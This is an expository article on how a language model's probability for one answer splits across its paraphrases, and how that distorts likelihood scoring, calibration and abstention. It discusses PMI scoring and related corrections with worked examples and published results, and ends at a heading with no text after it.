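# How probability split across paraphrases distorts measures of language model confidence and truthfulness

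## How one answer's probability divides among its wordings

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and a chatbot uses these probabilities to build its replies one small piece at a time. Researchers also use them to judge which answer the model favours and how confident it is. But each probability applies to one exact string of characters, while a correct answer is a fact that can usually be worded in many ways.

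A *surface form* is one exact wording of an answer, including its spelling and capitalization. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so the probability a model assigns to "USA" cannot also go to "United States". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. Wordings that mean the same thing divide a fixed total of probability, and this division need not reflect any doubt about the fact.

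### String probability, meaning probability and wording share

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens so far. The *string probability* of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_j P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer.

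In an invented example, someone asks a model "Who wrote Frankenstein?", and the model has five possible answers, with one token per word. A real model would spread some probability over thousands of other strings. The first token is "Mary" with probability 0.45, "It" with 0.25, "Percy" with 0.20 or "Lord" with 0.10. After "Mary" comes "Shelley" with probability 0.78 or "Wollstonecraft" with 0.22. Every other token is certain. "Mary Shelley" has a string probability of 0.45 × 0.78, or about 0.35, and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" has 0.45 × 0.22, or about 0.10.

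| Answer | String probability | Meaning probability | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley" | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "It was written by Mary Shelley" | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| "Percy Shelley" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "Lord Byron" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The top three rows name the same person, who did write the book. Their probabilities add up to 0.70, and this sum is the *meaning probability* of the answer, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define as the total over every string that shares the meaning. The *wording share* is the fraction of that total which falls on one particular string. By definition, then:

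**string probability = meaning probability × wording share**

The model puts 0.70 on the truth, but its best single string shows only 0.35, because that string has half the share.

The identity is the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and it holds for any model as long as each string has one meaning. It would fail for the bare answer "Shelley", which could mean either Mary or Percy. In practice, only the left-hand side is easy to compute, because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can score a given string exactly. Computing the sum requires a complete list of the ways to say the answer, and Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that such a list rarely exists.

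Very small differences in wording, such as capitalization, can split an answer's probability. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned several variants of one model on the same data and found that the variants often began the same answer differently, with "Special" or "special". Averaging their predictions would divide the answer's probability between the two forms.

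### When a test lists only one wording

Multiple-choice tests are the most common case in which a single wording represents a whole answer. Under *likelihood scoring*, the evaluator computes the string probability of each listed option given the question and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. The method is repeatable and needs little compute because the model doesn't generate any text.

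How much the wording of an answer matters depends on the test format. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two formats in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. In the lettered format, the model sees all the options, and the evaluator scores the letters A to D. Paraphrases of an answer don't compete with a letter in the same way, because the prompt asks for a label. But small models often have trouble matching an answer to its letter. Qian and colleagues found the cloze format more informative for smaller *base models*, which are trained only to predict text and have no later instruction tuning. The lettered format became increasingly competitive as models grew. The cloze format is therefore still a sensible choice for much work on early training, even though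 it is more exposed to the effects of wording.

Suppose a cloze test asks who wrote Frankenstein, and a model gives "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" a probability of 0.10, "Percy Shelley" 0.20 and "Lord Byron" 0.10. The evaluator takes "Percy Shelley" as the model's answer and marks it wrong, although the model puts a total of 0.70 on the right author across the wordings of Mary Shelley's name. The model would have passed if the test had listed "Mary Shelley" instead. Holtzman and colleagues describe a real case in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was asked which North American country has the most people. GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada", but scored "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

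Longer wordings also tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the string probability by a number no greater than one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that raw scoring may therefore often select the shortest option. The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which takes the logarithm of the string probability, turning the product into a sum, and divides it by the number of tokens, characters or bytes.

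Averaging log-probability over tokens happens to work in the Frankenstein test. The three-token "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" gets ln(0.10)/3 = −0.77 and the two-token "Percy Shelley" gets ln(0.20)/2 = −0.80, so the true answer narrowly wins. But suppose the model moved 0.05 of Percy's 0.20 to the sentence "It was written by Percy Shelley", and a test compared that sentence with plain "Mary Shelley". Raw scoring would pick the true name, 0.35 against 0.05. Averaging would pick the false sentence, which scores ln(0.05)/6 = −0.50 against ln(0.35)/2 = −0.52 for the true name. Length is only a rough stand-in for wording share, because a long phrase can be the usual way to put something and a short one can be rare. Kuhn and colleagues note that averaging over tokens has had empirical success but has little theoretical justification, and that using it in uncertainty estimates amounts to assuming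 that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

### When one wording stands for confidence

The same halving from 0.70 to 0.35 does a different kind of damage when someone reads the probability as a degree of confidence. A confidence measure has good *calibration* if, among all the answers it scores at 0.7, about 70% are right. The common yardstick is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main measure. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

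$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

If a model's probabilities on each of a hundred questions match those in the Frankenstein table, and its leading answer is right on seventy of them, then using meaning probability as the confidence score gives a calibration error of zero. Using the probability of the best string instead gives a confidence of 0.35 against an accuracy of 0.70, so the error is 0.35. The model then looks badly underconfident, entirely because of the wording share.

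Confidence scores matter most where a system acts on them. In the standard arrangement, described by Lin and Dong (2026) in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, a system answers when its reliability score reaches a threshold and declines otherwise, and its operator monitors the error rate among the answers it gives. With an *abstention threshold* of 0.5, a system that scores "Mary Shelley" by its string probability declines to say who wrote Frankenstein, while one that adds up the probabilities of all wordings of that answer responds correctly.

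Setting a threshold well requires that right answers score above wrong ones, which is a separate property from calibration. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this property as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1, and a score unrelated to correctness gives 0.5. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Conversely, halving every confidence score in a well-calibrated set ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

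The split also affects which of these properties researchers can measure. For free-form answers, Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC to the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) because, they argued, the Brier score would require the total probability of all wordings of the correct answer.

Some measures look at the whole spread of possible answers and not just the leading one. *Entropy* is the usual choice:

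$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The five strings in the Frankenstein table have an entropy of 1.50 nats. The three meanings, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, have an entropy of 0.80 nats, which Kuhn and colleagues call *semantic entropy*. The difference of about 0.70 nats is uncertainty about phrasing. It equals the entropy among the three wordings of the true answer, 0.99 nats, multiplied by their total probability of 0.70. A model with no doubt about the author but ten equally probable ways of naming her would have a string entropy of 2.30 nats, so it would seem more uncertain than the model in the table, which gives the wrong people a total probability of 0.30.

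### Equal and unequal shares

Whether the split changes a model's choice or only its apparent confidence depends on how the wording shares compare. Let two options A and B have meaning probabilities $M_A$ and $M_B$, and let the listed wordings have shares $s_A$ and $s_B$. By the identity, the ratio of their string probabilities is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{M_A}{M_B} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

Equal shares leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. If every listed wording in the Frankenstein case had a share of one half, the scores would be 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and likelihood scoring would make the right choice. Each score would be only half the probability of its meaning, which would put the top answer below the 0.5 threshold. If the options cover everything the model might mean, dividing each score by the sum of all three corrects this and gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

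Unequal shares can also change the order of the options. An option A with the greater meaning probability ranks below B whenever $s_A/s_B$ is less than $M_B/M_A$. For Mary against Percy Shelley that limit is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29, and "Percy Shelley" has a share of 1. Mary therefore still ranks above Percy if her listed option is "It was written by Mary Shelley", which has a share of 0.36, but not if it is "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", which has a share of 0.14. In the second case, dividing by the total gives the true answer 0.25 and the false one 0.50, because rescaling all the options alike cannot change their order.

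The effect of this split also depends on how close the answers' total probabilities are. If the true answer has 0.70 and its rival 0.20, the true answer can still score higher when the share of its probability on the scored wording is less than a third of the rival's share. At 0.40 against 0.38, a share just 6% smaller is enough for it to lose. The disadvantage is also systematic. Holtzman and colleagues observe that scoring without a correction favours options with fewer paraphrases, which would tend to help a date or a single name against an explanation.

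The share of an answer's probability that falls on one wording also varies between questions, so string probability can rank answers differently from meaning probability. If the share were always one half, the two rankings would match, and an operator could halve the threshold. Suppose the model, asked when Frankenstein first appeared, gives "1818" a probability of 0.45, "In 1818" 0.05, and wrong years the other half. "1818" then ranks above "Mary Shelley" by string probability, 0.45 to 0.35, but below it by meaning probability, 0.50 to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.4 on string probability, an operator would accept the date and withhold the author. Many such pairs in a set of questions would lower the AUROC as well as the calibration.

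### Rewording the answer and rewording the question

All of this concerns different wordings of an *answer* to one fixed question. A larger literature studies rewordings of the *question*, and the two are easy to confuse. Matta and colleagues treat them as separate requirements: a confidence score should stay the same across equivalent prompts and across equivalent responses. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, distinguish how to ask a question from what the evaluator scores, and argue that earlier work on fragile benchmarks focused mainly on how to ask.

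A model can give different probabilities to two wordings of the same answer without being inconsistent. "Mary Shelley" at 0.35 and "It was written by Mary Shelley" at 0.25 are two entries in a single distribution, so both figures can be right. The error comes from reading either figure as the model's confidence in the fact. By contrast, if the meaning probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when the question is reworded as "Name the author of Frankenstein", the model is inconsistent.

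A new question can, however, change the wording shares without changing the meaning probability. A bare name is a natural reply to "Name the author", so the 0.25 on the full sentence might move to "Mary Shelley", raising that string from 0.35 to 0.60 while the total stays at 0.70. Anyone tracking only that string would report that the prompt had a large effect.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that likelihood scoring exaggerates the effect of prompts. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under likelihood scoring. It fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether the written answers matched the correct one in meaning. With this change in scoring, the average rank correlation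 between templates for the four open models tested rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Paraphrase probably does not account for all of that gap, because other things changed too. Some templates swapped lettered options for numbered ones, and the judge assessed text that the models had written, while likelihood scoring used only the probabilities of the options. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are better evidence about the role of equivalent answers. There Hua and colleagues also used a rule-based checker that recognises different ways of writing the same mathematical expression. It gave a rank correlation of 0.96, about the same as the judge.

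## Dividing out how likely an answer is in general

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for surface-form competition in the same 2021 paper that named it. Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are not on the list, and these strings take probability away from "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then receive a higher probability than the correct answer.

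"Whirlpool bath" is an improbable string in almost any context, so its low probability after this question reveals little about whether it is the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues therefore compare each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic prompt:

$$\text{PMI score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

The evaluator takes the option with the highest score as the model's choice. The logarithm of such a ratio is called pointwise mutual information, hence the name *PMI scoring*. If the question makes "Whirlpool bath" ten thousand times more probable and "Puddle" only a hundred times more probable, "Whirlpool bath" gets the higher score, even if "Puddle" is still the more probable string.

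For CommonsenseQA the generic prompt is "? the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is the single word "because". Holtzman and colleagues call the method domain-conditional PMI, because the prompt indicates what kind of text should follow. They found that a model's estimates of an option's probability varied wildly when it had no prompt. OpenAI's researchers had used a similar ratio a year earlier in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. Their generic prompt was "Answer: " or "A: ", and they used the ratio on only three benchmarks, where it had helped on development questions.

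### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 splits of 13 datasets. The tests were zero-shot, so the prompts contained no worked examples. At every model size, PMI scoring was best or tied for best on at least 10 splits. With the largest GPT-3, PMI scoring beat raw likelihood on 12 splits, tied on 1 and lost on 3. The table gives that model's accuracy, in percent, on six of the splits.

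| Test | Guessing | Generic prompt only | Raw likelihood | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

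The "generic prompt only" column comes from a check by Holtzman and colleagues, who left out the question and picked whichever option was most probable after the generic prompt.

The gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is almost 25 points, but PMI scoring lowered GPT-3's score by about ten points on ARC-Easy and four on HellaSwag. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *OLMES*, which compared four scoring rules on fifteen later open models. PMI was always the best rule on OpenBookQA and never the best on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag. They recommend it for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses it for those three.

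Holtzman and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each dataset where PMI scoring did not consistently do best. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the best continuation of a passage. The dataset's makers generated candidate endings with GPT-2, and many of the wrong ones are on topic but so strange that a reader can often reject them without seeing the passage. Such an ending is improbable after any prompt, so dividing by its generic probability removes evidence that it is wrong.

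ARC-Easy consists of school science questions that a simple retrieval or word-matching program can solve. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among its answers, such as the explanation that clouds form when "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". When the correct answer is a stock phrase, the division puts it at a disadvantage because the phrase is likely in general.

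The remaining failure, which has little to do with paraphrase, is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. With the smallest GPT-3, PMI reached 53.5%, while scoring by the generic prompt alone, which gives the same answer every time, reached 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to questions that needed more reasoning than the models could do.

They also suggest why length normalisation often helps. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a string is a rough guide to how rare the string is. Dividing the log-probability by length would then crudely correct for rarity. The two corrections can still have opposite effects, as on HellaSwag, where length normalisation raised accuracy by almost 20 points and PMI scoring lowered it.

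### What remains after the division

The wording-share identity shows what PMI scoring removes and what it leaves. As before, $M$ is the meaning probability and $s$ the wording share. With the subscript $q$ for values after the question and $g$ for values after the generic prompt, the identity gives

$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{generic prompt})} = \frac{M_q}{M_g} \times \frac{s_q}{s_g}$$

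If a wording has the same share of its answer's total probability after the question and after the generic prompt, the second factor is one and the rarity of the wording cancels. In the Frankenstein example, "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" had a string probability of 0.10 after the question, a seventh of the 0.70 on Mary Shelley. If the model puts a total of 0.0007 on all wordings of Mary Shelley after the generic prompt "The author is", and a seventh of that on the long name, the long name's PMI score is 0.10/0.0001, or 1,000. "Mary Shelley", with half the total after each prompt, gets 0.35/0.00035, which is also 1,000, so the test writer's choice between the two names doesn't affect the score. If "Percy Shelley" has a probability of 0.0004 after the generic prompt, his score is 0.20/0.0004, or 500, and the true author scores higher under either name.

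Holtzman and colleagues wanted this result, but the remaining quantity is $M_q/M_g$, the factor by which the question raises the probability of the meaning. A meaning that was already likely without the question can have a high probability even if the question raises it only slightly.

Suppose a test asks who wrote *Hamlet* and offers "Shakespeare" and "Thomas Kyd", a playwright of the same period. Assume each man has only one name, so paraphrase plays no role. After the question, the model gives Shakespeare a probability of 0.90 and Kyd 0.05. After "The author is", it gives Shakespeare 0.02, because many sentences about authors concern him, and Kyd 0.0001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives PMI scores of 45 for Shakespeare and 500 for Kyd. PMI scoring therefore selects Kyd, although raw likelihood would have correctly selected Shakespeare.

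PMI scoring therefore ranks options by meaning probability only under fairly strict conditions. It does so if the shares stay fixed and the listed meanings are equally common after the generic prompt. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes the method as removing a model's bias toward options that are likely regardless of the question. This description fits the algebra better than the original account, because the division penalises options that are likely in general, whether because of their wording or their meaning.

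On OpenBookQA, the option to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability after the generic prompt was correct only 10.6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The right answers there tend to be strings that are improbable in general, so any rule that lowers the scores of common strings should do well. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, choosing the most probable option after the generic prompt was right much more often than guessing, and PMI scoring reduced accuracy. COPA does not fit this pattern well, because the same method was slightly better than guessing there and PMI scoring still gained four points. Even so, the large gain on OpenBookQA is weak evidence about paraphrase, because a string's generic probability does not distinguish rare wording from rare meaning.

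The shares can also change between the two prompts. After "The author is", hardly anyone would continue with "It was written by Percy Shelley". Suppose that sentence has a probability of 0.05 after the question, as in the earlier example, and 0.0000004 after the generic prompt. Its PMI score is 125,000, against 1,000 for plain "Mary Shelley". The false answer scores higher because its wording fits naturally after the question but not after the generic prompt. A generic prompt such as "Answer:" would distort the scores less here, so an evaluator's choice of generic prompt can determine which answer scores highest.

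The ratio is also not a degree of confidence, since a score of 1,000 cannot be a probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that converting such scores into a proper distribution would require a sum over every possible string. That sum would take too much computation, and it would be unreliable because models estimate very small probabilities poorly. PMI scoring may help pick an option, but it does not recover the 0.70 that the Frankenstein model puts on Mary Shelley, which is the figure needed for calibration or an abstention threshold.

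### Questions that compete for an answer

Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, and Bayes' rule gives another way to write the ratio. If the generic probability is simply $P(y)$, then

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The question $x$ is the same for every option, so $P(x)$ has no effect on the ranking. PMI scoring therefore picks the answer that makes the question most probable.

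Wiegreffe and colleagues based an objection on this. For a given answer, the probabilities of all possible questions also add up to one, so the questions it could answer must share that total. If the answer is Shakespeare, the question could be about *Hamlet*, *Macbeth*, the sonnets or dozens of other works, and each gets a small part. Kyd is the answer to far fewer questions, so any one of them can get a larger part. An answer that fits many questions therefore gets an artificially low score. They conclude that there is no reason in principle to expect PMI scoring to select the most probable meaning.

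Discounting common answers is sometimes right, however. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that, on tests that use the same labels for every question, GPT-3 favoured labels that are common words. On DBPedia, a test that sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, the model predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally frequent. How common the word "book" is in general is no evidence about an entry's topic. If every option is equally likely to be correct before anyone reads the question, then by Bayes' rule, the most likely answer is the option that makes the question most probable, which is also the option an ideal PMI score would pick.

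Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of ratio in *contextual calibration*. They replace the test item with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. In one prompt with a positive and a negative film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. They then divide each label's probability on a real item by its probability on the content-free input, so that "N/A" would get the same score for every label. On DBPedia, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% with no examples in the prompt. Despite its name, the method corrects a bias toward certain labels and is not designed to match confidence with accuracy.

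The choice of empty input matters here too. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, and 79.4% with "the man."

Holtzman and colleagues report that PMI scoring beat contextual calibration on four of the five datasets they could compare for the largest GPT-3. But they took the contextual calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues, who used different prompts. On AG News, a news topic classification dataset, uncorrected GPT-3 scored 75.4% in one paper and 43.9% in the other. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which correction is better.

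The case for dividing is much weaker when common answers are correct more often. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) applies a PMI-style score to medical diagnoses, with a setting for the strength of the correction. A strength of zero gives ordinary likelihood, and a strength of one gives the full PMI correction. The paper warns that a strength above one can penalise common but correct diagnoses too heavily. The *Hamlet* example shows that a strength of one can already be too much. A disease that is common among patients is a better guess than a rare one with the same symptoms, and a full correction removes that advantage.

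PMI scoring has had mixed results in later tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it helped when the prompt did not include the answer options, but generally hurt the strongest models when the prompt did include them. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. PMI scoring improved their accuracy when the correct option was the shorter one and reduced it when the correct option was longer, with little or no gain on average.

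### COPA Flipped

Holtzman and colleagues also used COPA, a test of cause and effect in which each question has two options, to try to show that competition between wordings had held back the other scoring methods. One of their examples begins "The bar closed because" and gives the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The second is the better answer, since bars usually close at a set time, but GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability.

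*COPA Flipped* puts each option in the prompt and scores the same text after it. The evaluator measures the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", then chooses the option that makes it more probable. Because the scored text is the same for both options, the number of paraphrases an option has cannot raise or lower its score. In the bar example, this method gave the right answer.

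Holtzman and colleagues also replaced "it was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30AM". This lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to about −20 in the original format, while the log-probability of "the bar closed" in the flipped format stayed at about −12. The example shows how stable the flipped score can be, but the two times are different claims rather than paraphrases, so a model could reasonably give them different probabilities.

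On COPA Flipped, raw likelihood, length normalisation and PMI scoring had exactly the same accuracy at every model size. Holtzman and colleagues treat the good performance of all the methods there as support for their account. The methods had to tie because every option has the same scored string, and therefore the same length and generic probability. Dividing both scores by the same number cannot change which is larger. Gu and colleagues make the same point about WinoGrande, where the scored text is also identical for every option. The methods would have tied on COPA Flipped even if paraphrases had never affected any COPA question.

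Comparing raw likelihood's scores on COPA and COPA Flipped tests whether competing wordings lower the score. If they do, the score should be higher on COPA Flipped, which removes them.

| Model size | Raw, COPA | PMI, COPA | All three methods, COPA Flipped | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.2 | +2.2 |
| 350M | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| 760M | 69.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 | +1.0 |
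| 1.6B | 69.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | +4.0 |
| 2.7B | 68.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| 6.7B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 | +1.0 |
| 13B | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | −0.2 |
| 175B | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 | −1.6 |

Flipping the questions raises the raw score at four model sizes, lowers it at three and leaves it unchanged at one. On average, it adds 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points from PMI scoring on the original questions. PMI scoring helps most at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, where it adds between four and six points, but flipping the questions doesn't raise the raw score at any of those sizes.

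Most of the changes are small. The development set has 500 questions, according to Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, so the drop at 13 billion parameters amounts to one question. An accuracy near 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

The flipped questions may also be harder for other reasons. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites and that flipping a sentence can disturb what its pronouns refer to. They suggest that PMI scoring did better on the original questions because the phrasing was more natural. Awkward phrasing in the flipped questions could therefore have hidden a benefit from removing the competition, so the experiment does not refute their account.

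A clear rise would not have proved it either, because flipping a question removes the effects of both an option's wording and how common its meaning is. The rise could have come from correcting a general preference for common answers. Separating the two effects requires changing the wording while keeping the meaning fixed. Janeiro and colleagues later did this with English and Spanish models trained on the same material, and PMI scoring only slightly narrowed a gap they attribute to phrasing.

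## When the split can change a multiple-choice answer

Because a gain from PMI scoring is only indirect evidence about competing wordings, Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to measure the competition itself. They define it as the total probability that the listed options lose to their unlisted paraphrases. If $M_\ell$ is the meaning probability of option $\ell$ and $P(\ell \mid x)$ is its string probability, then

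$$\text{competition} = \sum_{\ell} \big(M_\ell - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

The Frankenstein test lists "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", "Percy Shelley" and "Lord Byron" as options. The first option's meaning has a probability of 0.70, but the listed string has only 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is on other wordings of the same answer, which compete with the listed one. The two rivals have only one wording each, so they face no such competition.

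Nobody can compute $M_\ell$ for a real model, but the string probabilities of the listed options are easy to add up. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this sum the *probability mass on answer choices*, or *PMA*:

$$\text{PMA} = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x)$$

The meaning probabilities of all the options add up to at most one. The competition therefore cannot exceed 1 − PMA, which is the probability the model places on anything not listed. (This assumes that no option is the beginning of another, as "2" is of "200". At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions in their study broke this rule.)

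### A bound on the damage

Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, and these are the only options. PMA is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 elsewhere. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, still short of 0.55. Competition therefore cannot have changed the choice. In general, the choice is safe whenever

$$1 - \text{PMA} < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

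The second option's probability appears on both sides and cancels. If $R$ is the total probability on the third and lower options, the condition becomes

$$2\,P(\text{top option}) + R > 1$$

An option with more than half of all the probability is therefore always safe. One with a little less can also be safe if some of the remaining probability is on options that have no chance of being chosen.

The Frankenstein test fails the condition by a wide margin. PMA is 0.40, so 0.60 lies off the list, and "Percy Shelley" leads by only 0.10. Competition did change the answer in this case. But the condition also fails if the test lists plain "Mary Shelley" at 0.35, even though the choice is then correct. PMA rises to 0.65, and the unlisted 0.35 still exceeds the lead of 0.15, although all of it belongs to other wordings of the correct answer. A failed condition therefore means only that competition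 could have changed the answer. With a real model, much of the unlisted probability may go to text that matches none of the options.

### Hiding and showing the options

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models. Meta's OPT 30B and OpenAI's GPT-3 models curie and davinci were base models. The other three, Google's FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, had further training, mostly to follow instructions. The questions came from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects.

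Each question appeared in three formats. In the first, the model saw only the question. In the second, it also saw the options in a sentence, such as "snacks, naps, kites, or warmth". Both formats scored the full text of each option. The third listed the options under letters and scored only the letters. The prompts contained zero, one, two, four or eight worked examples.

The table compares the question-only and lettered formats on MMLU with one worked example. All figures are percentages, and "safe" is the share of questions where the bound rules out any effect of competition.

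| Model | PMA, hidden options | PMA, letters | Safe, hidden options | Safe, letters | Accuracy, hidden options | Accuracy, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 97.9 | 0.9 | 78.3 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| curie | 2.6 | 98.5 | 1.4 | 78.8 | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| davinci | 4.4 | 98.7 | 2.8 | 88.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4 | 97.6 | 1.3 | 93.7 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| FLAN-T5 | 3.4 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 98.3 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
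| text-davinci-003 | 4.9 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 65.3 |

With letters and one example, PMA was above 97% for every model on all three datasets. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the three tuned models' choices on any dataset.

The condition requires a clear favourite as well as a high PMA. With letters and no examples, OPT 30B had a PMA of 81% on MMLU, but the bound held for under 4% of the questions. The prompt had led the model to predict that a letter would come next, but not to strongly favour any one letter.

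When the options were hidden, the bound ruled out a changed answer for at most 19.6% of questions, even with the best combination of model, dataset and number of examples. The study therefore does not settle how often competition changed answers in this format, which is the one in which Holtzman and colleagues described the problem. It does show that evaluators can make the problem nearly impossible by changing the format.

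Wiegreffe and colleagues also separated the effect of the question from that of the options. On MMLU with no examples, showing the options without any question raised the average PMA from zero to 67%. Adding the question raised PMA by only 3 more points but accuracy by about 12. PMA therefore mostly measures whether the model has picked up the expected form of the answer.

### More probability on the options, fewer right answers

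If competition were the main limit on accuracy, prompts with a higher PMA should give higher accuracy. They did for the tuned FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.00. For OPT 30B and curie, the correlations were negative, between −0.84 and −0.91 on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and about −0.4 to −0.5 on OpenBookQA. For davinci, the correlation changed sign from one dataset to another.

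These correlations mostly compare the three formats with each other, because the format accounts for most of the variation in PMA. Changing the format also changes the task. OPT 30B and curie scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on lettered MMLU, probably because they could not reliably connect an answer with its letter. Such a loss would hide any benefit from removing the competition.

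On CommonsenseQA with one example, listing the options in a sentence, without letters, lowered curie's accuracy from 52.4% to 37.6% and davinci's from 63.5% to 51.3%, so trouble with letters isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy may have dropped because a base model tends to repeat text it has just seen, which makes every listed option likely, including the wrong ones.

The results are good evidence against using PMA as a guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence that competition was harmless.

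They also help explain why PMI scoring helped with hidden options but usually hurt the strongest models when the options were shown. With hidden options and one example, it raised davinci's accuracy on MMLU from 38.5% to 41.8%. With lettered options and two examples, it cut text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 66.7% to 53.4%. The bound held for 99.9% of those questions, so there was almost no competition to correct, and the division in PMI scoring could only disturb the ranking in other ways. OpenBookQA was an exception. There, PMI scoring changed the same model's accuracy with lettered options by only about a point, up or down. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend hidden options with a correction for base models, and lettered options without a correction for instruction-tuned models.

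### Confidence and letter bias

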